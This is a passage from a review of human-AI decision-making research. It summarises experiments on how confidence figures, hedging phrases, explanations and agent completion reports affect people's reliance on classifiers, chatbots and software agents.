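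People are often poor judges of their own ability. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, classified 90.6% of 128 people as overconfident at predicting incomes. In a second study with 159 people, AI advice with confidence scores raised accuracy, but the researchers attribute this to people agreeing too much with the AI rather than assessing its advice critically. Seeing an AI's confidence can also distort people's confidence in themselves, which *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found moves towards the AI's. Someone who is right 60% of the time but feels 70% sure may become more overconfident when working with a classifier that reports 85% confidence. The same effect would help an overconfident person whose confidence is higher than the classifier's.

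### A classifier with a record of its own mistakes

A user can see from a confidence figure that a case is doubtful, but not what sort of case it is. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on confidence figures by having software learn where the classifier fails. Their 272 participants judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 in 2018. The classifier was a *random forest*, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, and it was 80% accurate on new cases.

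Their method for finding its strengths and weaknesses has three steps:

1. Run the random forest on the data used to train it, and label each of its predictions right or wrong.
2. Train one more decision tree to predict this label from the person's attributes. A decision tree asks a series of simple questions, so each branch ends in a group of similar people.
3. For each group, compute how often the random forest was right, and show that figure whenever a new person falls into the group.

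Behzad and colleagues call this the "flaw decision tree". After they balanced its training data to contain equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, it was 66% accurate at predicting whether the random forest was right. This is better than chance on balanced data, but far from reliable. Part of the difficulty may be that the random forest was right 90% of the time on its training data but only 80% of the time on new people, so the tree was trained without many of the mistakes it would later need to predict.

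Five groups of about 50 people did ten practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, with feedback after each one:

| What the group saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and a notice that the AI is 80% accurate overall | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, the AI's accuracy for similar people, and its overall accuracy | 81.5% |

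The last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI, and slightly better than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. Confidence seems to have helped here and not in 2020, probably mainly because these participants were right 78% of the time on their own, almost as often as the AI. A confidence figure helps most when people and the AI are about equally accurate, as in the icing example.

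However, the comparison with the group that had no AI is weaker than it looks, because Behzad and colleagues recruited that group separately. They randomly assigned the other participants to different kinds of report, so the group that saw only the AI's answer is a fairer baseline. Compared with that group, accuracy was 3.5 points higher with the confidence figure (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 7) and 2.5 points higher with the figure for similar people (roughly −1 to 6). Behzad and colleagues also write that any information about the AI's performance improved accuracy, but the notice about overall accuracy did not improve it significantly.

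### The harm done by a misleading figure

The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues chose these so that four had a reported confidence below 80%, which gave fair warning, and four had one above 80%, which was misleading. The table gives odds ratios for accepting the AI's answer, compared with people who saw only the answer.

| Report | AI right | AI wrong, with a high figure | AI wrong, with a low figure |
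|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.3 (not significant) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Confidence | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Participants accepted more wrong answers when the confidence figure was high and fewer when it was low. If they would otherwise have accepted 80% of the wrong answers, a confidence figure would raise this to 92% for the four with high figures and lower it to 71% for the four with low figures. These effects nearly cancel, and neither report significantly changed how often people accepted wrong answers overall. Accuracy improved because participants accepted more of the AI's right answers. In a real system, the balance would depend on how often errors come with a high figure, which the researchers fixed at half.

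Behzad and colleagues conclude that reporting strengths and weaknesses calibrated people's trust slightly better than reporting confidence did. But the two groups did not differ significantly, and the group that saw confidence had the higher average score.

The two reports were unlikely to work very differently, because participants saw a percentage in both cases. The flaw decision tree could have described the weak spot in words, for instance that the AI often misjudges older people who work part-time. Behzad and colleagues considered showing the path through the tree but decided that it might overwhelm people, so participants instead read a line such as "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". They also chose cases in which the two kinds of figure were on the same side of 80%. The experiment therefore compared two similar numbers and did not test whether a *description* of a classifier's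 weaknesses would help. A description might well do more for someone like Ben, who could recognise the part-time workers as people he knows about.

Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ between groups, and nobody asked them to estimate how likely the AI was to be right in a particular case. The study gives good evidence about reliance and some about results, but little about comprehension.

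### Do people notice when confidence is wrong?

The misleading cases in that experiment were single errors. A classifier can also be consistently overconfident or underconfident, and a user who noticed this could in principle correct for it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people do notice, in two experiments with 126 participants each. Participants decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Alone, they were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

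In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs with the AI, without learning which answers were correct. They then judged whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. In the second, Li and colleagues told participants before the practice which of these the AI was, and gave them feedback on each practice photograph. Everyone then did 30 more photographs without feedback.

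| | Average confidence 60% | Average confidence 70% | Average confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the miscalibration, untold | 29% | – | 26% |
| Recognised the miscalibration, told | 76% | – | 74% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI, untold | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI, told | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

People who received no help did slightly worse than chance at recognising miscalibration, given three options to choose from. Most thought the AI was well calibrated. This is understandable, because they never saw the correct answers, and ten photographs would have been too few to judge by even if they had. An AI that is right 80% of the time would still get seven or fewer right in about a third of sets of ten.

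Miscalibration still led people to follow more of the overconfident AI's wrong advice and to reject more of the underconfident AI's right advice. In both cases, they gained less from the AI than people who used the well-calibrated version.

Telling people about the problem made them aware of it but did not significantly improve their answers. Those with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, so the benefit and harm roughly cancelled out. They also rated its predictions as less trustworthy (4.4 instead of 5.2 on the questionnaire), although its accuracy had not changed. Li and colleagues suggest that distrusting the confidence figure led people to distrust the AI's answers too.

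The wording of the notice may have contributed to people's rejection of the overconfident AI's advice. The notice illustrated overconfidence with an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the gap for the AI in the study was only 10. A participant who subtracted 20 points from a report of 80% would get 60% and sensibly reject the advice, because 60% is below her own 65%. If she subtracted the correct 10 points, she would get 70% and accept the advice. The wording can't explain why people also kept rejecting the underconfident AI's advice, because the same mistake would have made them trust that AI too much. Still, it suggests that designers should report the size of the error as well as its direction.

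Li and colleagues matched only the AI's average confidence to its average accuracy, so even the "well-calibrated" version may have been miscalibrated at some confidence levels.

### Learning to correct the figure

More recent evidence suggests that people can correct for bad confidence figures if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, read which colour the AI had picked as most numerous and its confidence, and then judged whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. Participants learned the correct answer after each of 50 trials and earned a cent for each correct judgment.

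| The AI's confidence | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence that was too high or too low about as well as they learned to use the standard version. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people given reversed confidence were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

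Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation. If *c* is the confidence that the AI reports and *v* is how likely the participant thinks it is to be right, then

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly she responds to the figure it reports. Someone who takes every report at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. After each trial, both numbers shift in proportion to how wrong her belief was. Participants began with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69, so they treated a report of 10% as about 29%, 50% as about 65%, and 90% as about 89%, raising the lower reports and leaving the highest almost unchanged. Participants who learned to read the reversed figure correctly ended with a *w* of about −2. Those who failed ended near zero, having learned to ignore the figure but not to invert it.

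This is encouraging, but the conditions were very favourable. The AI's confidence differed so much between right and wrong answers that an ideal observer could have told them apart 97% of the time, and participants had no opinions of their own to weigh against the AI's. They also got immediate feedback, whereas a lender may wait years to find out whether a loan was good, and never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Users in that position are closer to Li and colleagues' participants, or to the grid-world players who obeyed a robot's random reports for four drives. Users can at least in principle correct a numerical report, for example by subtracting ten points, which is harder to do with a verbal one such as a chatbot's "fairly sure".

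### A squirrel among the cats and dogs

Low confidence should be most useful when a classifier is given something outside its training. A program trained only to recognize cats and dogs has to label a squirrel as one or the other, and an ordinary classifier may do so with high confidence. Any user can see that it is a squirrel, and so has information the classifier lacks.

In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of error with ordinary ones. Their 130 participants each checked five grids of 15 labelled pictures, with 18 seconds per grid, and lost 25 cents for every picture that ended with the wrong label. In each grid, ten pictures had correct labels and green borders, which meant the classifier was at least 80% confident. The other five had wrong labels and yellow borders, which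 meant it was less confident. These five errors were cats and dogs that the classifier had confused for one group of participants, and squirrels and other small mammals for the other group.

| | Errors on cats and dogs | Errors on other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 5 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Time per correction | 9.6 s | 9.1 s |
| Rated clarity of how the classifier works (1 to 5) | 2.85 | 3.18 |

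All three differences were significant. People who saw other animals felt they understood the classifier better, and their comments support this. One wrote that it did well with cats and dogs "but was lost when other animals were involved", which accurately describes its limits. People who saw it confuse cats and dogs had to guess at causes such as lighting or breed.

Yet the group with the better understanding corrected slightly fewer errors. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants became complacent because the classifier always flagged the strange animals, or that they traded accuracy for speed. They also warn that the difference is small (1.6 pictures over the whole experiment, or about 40 cents) and may be spurious. The two groups also had slightly different tasks. The group that saw only cats and dogs could always correct a yellow-bordered picture by choosing the opposite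 label, whereas the other group had to remember to choose "other".

Every yellow label was wrong and every green one was right, so participants could have scored perfectly by correcting only the yellow labels. Many also checked the green ones. One noticed that only the low-confidence labels were wrong and "ended up checking all the pictures anyway". This wasted time in the experiment but would be a good habit with a real classifier, which will sometimes label a squirrel as a cat with high confidence. Since no group worked without coloured borders, the study can't show how much the borders helped, only that people responded a little differently to the two kinds of error.

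### Visual puzzles and logic questions

With either a percentage or a coloured border, the user must still find the right answer alone. Whether she can depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the best kind of support also seems to depend on the task. They ran three studies with university students in science and engineering, and paid them for each correct answer.

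The first two studies used visual puzzles in which participants chose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. In the first, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence in their own answers hardly changed after they saw the AI's answer but rose after the explanation.

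In the second study, 100 people in five groups of 20 did ten hard puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. The group without the AI solved 24.6%. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, an image map, or the AI's probability for each option. These groups solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and did not differ significantly from one another. The group with probabilities scored highest and corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for the group with written explanations, but this difference could be due to chance (*p* = .055 across the groups).

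The argument about Ann and Ben helps to explain why no form of support stood out. People who solve a quarter of the puzzles alone should accept the AI's answer even when its confidence is as low as 30%, so after most warnings they should still accept it. They might do better if software made the choice for them. Cohen and colleagues calculated that software would have scored 69.5% by using the AI's answer whenever the AI's first choice was clearly more probable than its second, and the participant's answer otherwise. They calculated this afterwards from the answers of the group that saw probabilities, and have not tested the rule on new people.

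The third study gave 80 people ten verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI again answered six correctly.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
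| The answer and the AI's own explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People given the AI's explanations did significantly better than those given any other kind of support, and the differences were large. They were also the only group to beat the 60% that anyone could have scored by accepting every answer. They accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones, so the explanations seem to have helped them check the answers and not merely persuaded them. (The paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, probably by mistake, so the statistical evidence on corrections alone is uncertain.) Even with the explanations, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

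Cohen and colleagues think written reasons suit verbal questions because a reader can compare them directly with the text, but for a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. Unlike a percentage, a good explanation may also put Ann, from the earlier example, in Ben's position on a particular question by making her better at answering it.

But the studies differed in their models as well as their tasks. For the visual puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the explanations and a small specialised network produced the probabilities, while ChatGPT-5 produced both for the logic questions. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so the people who saw them were reading overconfident reports like those that misled participants in the income and photograph experiments. Well-calibrated probabilities might have worked much better on the same questions.

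## Language models and software agents that describe their own reliability

Chatbots usually show no percentage or coloured border beside their answers, so users have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right, although the software computes probabilities that would help them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how much of this information fails to reach users. The study had 301 participants and used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. These models are now old, so the exact numbers may not hold for current chatbots, but people's habits in reading answers have probably changed less.

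### Two gaps between a model and its users

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D and treat the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. For trivia questions with no fixed options, Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true" instead.

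Participants never saw these figures. Each read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Those given multiple-choice questions then answered the questions themselves. In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the model wrote by default.

Steyvers and colleagues scored both the model's confidence and the participants' estimates in two ways. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a perfect score is zero. To compute it, they grouped answers by confidence, found the gap in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination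 scores 1.

Suppose a user gives 20 of a chatbot's answers a 90% chance of being right and another 20 a 60% chance, and 12 of the first group and 10 of the second are right. Her estimates are 30 points too high for the first group and 10 for the second, so her calibration error is 0.20. Her AUC is 0.55, counting ties as half. If she then learned that the chatbot was less accurate than she had thought, she might lower her estimates to 60% and 50%. Her calibration would then be perfect, but her AUC would still be 0.55 because she would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

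| | Model's own confidence | People reading default explanations | People reading wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUC, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

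With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, regardless of which model wrote the explanations. The models' own probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers much better. This difference, the *discrimination gap*, is the more robust of the two findings.

The *calibration gap* is less consistent. People clearly overestimated GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions, but their estimates for GPT-4o were almost as well calibrated as the model's own confidence, which was somewhat too low. The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% on a larger sample to 63%, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been too optimistic. But the selection can't fully explain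 the overestimation, because it hardly changed PaLM 2's accuracy (51% to 50%), and people's calibration was worst for that model.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers than people who rated their knowledge lower. With GPT-3.5, the two groups' AUCs were 0.60 and 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

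A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations. The model began with some version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 words for short ones.

People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 25 for the difference between long and short explanations, meaning the results were 25 times as likely if the two differed in their effect on confidence as if they did not. The evidence that short explanations raised confidence above a bare statement was even stronger.

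Long explanations didn't help people identify the right answers. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the Bayes factor moderately favoured no difference. Steyvers and colleagues think people read superficially and treated length as a sign of quality.

This seems to conflict with Cohen and colleagues' finding that a model's written reasons helped students correct its mistakes on logic questions. The difference may be due to the tasks. A logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the model's argument. But a reader who doesn't know which country won a war can't check an explanation that names the wrong one, so the explanation can only make the answer sound better.

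### Matching the words to the model's confidence

The opening phrase strongly affected people's estimates, which were lowest after "I am not sure" and highest after "I am sure" for all three models. Users should therefore find it easier to tell good answers from bad ones if a chatbot says "I am not sure" when its internal confidence is low and "I am sure" when it is high.

Steyvers and colleagues used their existing ratings to simulate a chatbot whose phrases match its confidence. In the experiment, the phrase had no connection with the model's confidence, so the two matched only some of the time. The simulation kept only the ratings where they did. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match when confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

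The last column of the table shows the results. Matched wording closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap. It also improved calibration for every model. Results were similar in a further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the best scores on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5's users would have been 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20. Both are still better than with default explanations, but the gain in AUC is only a little over half as large as with the best cut-offs.

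No participant used a chatbot whose wording reliably matched its confidence, so the simulation also leaves out anything people would learn from using one. They might rely on the phrases more after seeing that "not sure" often precedes a mistake, or stop reading them after the first dozen.

With the best cut-offs, "somewhat sure" covered a range of only 10 to 20 points. Participants in the grid-world study likewise treated five labels as two. Such reports may need only a few clearly different phrases, at least when the user has a simple choice to make.

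The phrase "I am not sure" may match a model's confidence well even when the reasons that follow it are invented. Steyvers and colleagues got unsure explanations by telling the model to write them, whether or not its probabilities indicated any doubt. One physics question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose their velocity. Told to be unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. A shorter version of the explanation ended by recommending a different, wrong answer.

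### Better estimates without better answers

Matched wording didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Their answers were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5, which scored 52% alone, and 45% of the time with PaLM 2, which scored 47%.

People kept the model's answer in 82% of cases. In the other 18%, the model would have been right 39% of the time, and the people were right 33% of the time. Since 39% is well below either model's average, people had some success in spotting the weaker answers, but their replacements were less accurate still. Ann, in the income example, likewise gained nothing by overruling the classifier when its confidence was low.

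In ordinary life, a person who doubts a chatbot's answer can look it up or ask someone who knows. The experiment didn't allow this, so its accuracy results probably understate the value of a good warning. A warning that leads people to check a textbook can help even if they know nothing about the subject.

### How people read a hedge

Small changes in how a chatbot words its doubt can greatly affect how much people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a simulated trivia game to measure how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. No language model produced the answers.

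| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Small differences in this table mean little. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is about four people. "I am sure" scored 84% and "I'm sure" scored 88%, a difference that is presumably due to chance.

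Like the counts of moves in the grid-world study, these percentages measure reliance and don't show what probability people attached to each phrase. Steyvers and colleagues asked people directly for such probabilities.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in a more serious setting. In their pre-registered experiment, which they planned before collecting data, 404 participants answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. Some of its answers included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and others an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but".

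First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", made people less confident in the search engine and less likely to agree with it. A summary of the paper reports that hedges reduced over-reliance and made people's answers more accurate, particularly when the hedges were in the first person. Impersonal hedges, such as "it's not clear", therefore seem to have had less effect, although they convey much the same information. Perhaps people read the impersonal hedges as comments on the state of medicine, and the first-person ones as comments on the answer itself.

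Whether a hedge improves people's accuracy depends partly on how often the system is right. Suppose a hedge makes people reject an extra 30% of wrong answers and an extra 10% of right ones, and that people who reject an answer then answer correctly half the time. If the system is right on 50 questions out of 100, people gain 7.5 correct answers and lose 2.5. If it is right on 90, they gain 1.5 and lose 4.5. So a hedge that helps people with a weak system could hurt them with a strong one, unless the system hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

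A hedge could also help by prompting people to check. Kim and colleagues' participants could click on links to sources, but they did so on only about a tenth of occasions or fewer, according to a later paper on fact-checking. In a more recent experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), many people checked a model's medical answers even when the interface showed no uncertainty. The researchers suggest that the medical subject, wide awareness of chatbots' mistakes, and the prominent checking tools may explain this. Others didn't check, and one wrote, "I trusted the AI". Several participants complained that they couldn't tell how the system had arrived at its certainty values, which made the values hard to act on.

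### A certainty figure with no information in it

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining a model's uncertainty works better than just stating it. Jingyi Sun, a co-author, reports the same experiment in her doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), so the paper and the thesis count as one piece of evidence.

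The 208 participants each assessed eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false. Participants saw its verdict, a certainty percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents it had used. They had up to five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

Chance assigned each person to one of three conditions:

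- *Uncertainty explanation* (70 people). The text quoted passages that agreed or conflicted with each other and described how each one raised or lowered the model's certainty. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) had introduced this kind of explanation.
- *Verdict explanation* (69 people). The text summarised how the evidence supported the verdict.
- *No explanation* (69 people). A sentence repeated the verdict and the percentage.

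| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| High-certainty verdicts used | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Low-certainty verdicts used | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict (*p* = .164) or on their confidence in their own decisions (*p* = .652). People given verdict explanations were slightly more willing to accept both right and wrong verdicts. This would suggest that the explanations persuaded them, but the differences may be due to chance.

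The certainty percentage had a much clearer effect. Across all three groups, people used 62.6% of the verdicts with certainty above 50% and 46.5% of the others. But Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that certainty and correctness varied independently, which made a high-certainty verdict no more likely to be right than a low-certainty one. People were in effect following a random report, like the grid-world participants who obeyed random labels.

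The percentage was also hard to interpret from the screen alone. The windmill verdict read "False, with 31% certainty", which a reader could reasonably misread as meaning that the claim was probably true. The 31% can't be the probability of the verdict, because the model spread its probability over three labels (true, false and not enough information), and the most likely of three must have at least a third of the total. Warren and colleagues calculated uncertainty from how evenly the probabilities were spread. If the verdict had a probability of 70% and the other two labels had 20% and 10%, one natural way to turn such a measure into a percentage would give a certainty of only about 27%.

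Despite the uninformative figure, people used 73% of the right verdicts and only 36% of the wrong ones. They told them apart mainly by reading the documents. Only three people never opened any, and nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. That share was 83% among people without an explanation, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups, so the explanations seem to have saved some reading without making decisions noticeably worse.

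In trial sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and several answered by reading the documents and ignoring the AI. The time limit and the choice between using the verdict and doing more research were meant to draw attention back to the AI. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much difference they made, or whether the explanations would have mattered more without them. Participants also faced no penalty for choosing more research, because they received a flat fee and never had to do the research.

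People who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more often and its evidence less often (correlations of 0.43 and −0.29). The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and agreement with the AI within each of the three groups, which contradicts the 0.43. These average −0.29, so they are probably mislabeled correlations between trust and evidence use.

### From a single answer to a finished task

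Software agents use language models to carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing a program or managing a database. At the end, an agent may report that it has finished the task, that it has finished only part of it, or that it is unsure whether the result is right. These are after-task reports, like a robot's account of a failed grasp, but the agent's work can be long and mostly hidden from the user.

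Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Three of their twelve measures (calibration, discrimination and the Brier score) concern an agent's stated confidence. They warn that poor calibration leads users to trust an agent too much or to hold back unnecessarily, but software can compute all twelve measures without involving users, as it could for DARPA's programme.

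The chatbot experiments are some guide to how people would read an agent's report. A long, fluent account of the work may well raise their confidence whether or not the work is good, and they will probably respond quite differently to "done" and "unsure". But long tasks have several features that trivia questions lack.

A single report from a software agent can cover many results. Suppose a programming job has ten requirements and an agent meets each of them 97% of the time, independently of the others. It meets all ten only 74% of the time. The agent could accurately report 97% confidence in each part or 74% in the whole, and a user who mistook the first figure for the second might skip a necessary review. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study couldn't make this mistake, because each estimate was about one answer.

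A report of "partly done" is even harder to test. To understand it, the user needs to know which parts remain, how serious they are, and whether the finished parts work without them. Asking for one probability would miss most of this. A researcher could instead ask people to list the requirements the agent hasn't met, or to decide whether the program is safe to release as it stands.

An agent may also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by repeating each task and computing (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time. If an agent reports an 80% chance of success before a task and its own tests then fail, the report is out of date, as a robot's can be. A user who saw the agent do the same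 job well yesterday may not lower their expectations.

### Which jobs to check

The main decision for a user who receives finished work is often whether to check it. Suppose an undetected fault costs $500, and a review costs $50 and always finds the fault. Skipping the review is then worthwhile only if the work is more than 90% likely to be right. A report is useful if it separates the jobs above that threshold from those below it, which requires discrimination as well as calibration.

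Current confidence scores are not especially good at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 for one well-known method across 30 combinations of models and tasks. It also gives an example in which confidence is well calibrated, but cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers.

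An agent with a similar signal might do 100 jobs and get 75 right. It reports "done" on 39, of which 37 are right, and "unsure" on the other 61, of which 38 are right.

| What the user does | Reviews | Undetected faults | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 25 | $12,500 |
| Reviews everything | 100 | 0 | $5,000 |
| Reviews only the "unsure" jobs | 61 | 2 | $4,050 |

The reports save a modest $950 compared with reviewing everything. The saving depends on the user's patience, since 38 of the 61 reviews find nothing wrong. If she gets tired of them and starts accepting the "unsure" jobs too, her costs triple. An experiment with eight claims, or even 40 questions, is too short to show whether people keep checking after weeks of such warnings.

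An agent could include its test results when it reports that a task is done, and this evidence may help people, as evidence did in the fact-checking experiment. But Warren and colleagues' participants had two documents and up to five minutes for each claim, while the record of a long task may take hours to read. The agent may also have written the tests itself, in which case they could reflect any misunderstanding it had of the task.

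### When the work looks complete

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied how people use a longer piece of AI work. Participants planned four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat, and could use GPT-4's plans, from each of which the researchers had removed one key step. In the first study, 200 people chose whether to see the AI's plans, and in the second, this was randomized for 300 people. The researchers scored how closely each person's text resembled the AI's, which measures partial reliance better than a yes-or-no choice does.

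Participants who chose to see the AI's plan or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but didn't check the AI's work thoroughly and missed key information. They had reasons to be careful, at least in the first study, where they saw a warning that such systems make mistakes and that they should consider checking important information, and where the most complete plan for each event won $10.

People were also more confident in the AI and in themselves when they saw the AI's plan. The second study randomly assigned who saw the plan, so the plan itself probably caused this. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a similar pattern in an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues. A language model raised people's scores on logic problems by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Koch cautions that researchers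 still need to repeat such work in coding, writing and other fields.

The missing step resembles a common failure of agents, in which the result looks finished but lacks something the user needed. However, GPT-4's plans came with a general warning but no report on the plan itself, so the study can't show what people would do if GPT-4 had reported that the plan was complete. A follow-up could easily test this by telling one group that the plan is complete, another that a step may be missing, and a third that the plan doesn't cover transport. If only the third group filled the gap, reporting that a step may be missing would be of little use to someone who has to finish the job.

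## What the study designs share, where they differ, and how to build a stronger one

The ten experiments in the table cover the main kinds of report, from a pilot's confidence display to a chatbot's choice of words. Nearly all compare people who saw a report with people who saw less, but they differ a lot in what else they measured.

| Experiment | Report | Participants | Comparison groups | Test of comprehension | Behaviour recorded | Cost of a bad decision |
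|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter, 2006 | Confidence, updated during the task | 30 instructor pilots | Overall reliability only | Estimate of the aid's overall accuracy | Responses to ice, including reversals | A stall in a simulator |
| Desai and colleagues, 2013 | Confidence indicator during the task | 28 robot operators | No indicator | None reported | Switches between control modes | Lower pay |
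| Wang and colleagues, 2016 | Confidence or sensor readings | 140 online | Recommendation only | Self-rated understanding | Following the recommendation | Lost time in a game |
| Kunze and colleagues, 2019 | Animated heartbeat during a drive | 34 drivers | No display | Questions about the traffic; trust as a percentage | Gaze and takeovers | A crash in a simulator |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Confidence in each answer | 72 online | No confidence figure | None reported | Choosing one's own answer or the classifier's | A few cents |
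| Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020 | Clips of an agent's behaviour | 77 online | Other selections of clips | Ratings of ability and weak spots | None | None |
| Conlon and colleagues, 2022 | Confidence label before the task | 155 online | No report; random report | Quiz on the instructions | Share of moves left to the robot | Lower bonus |
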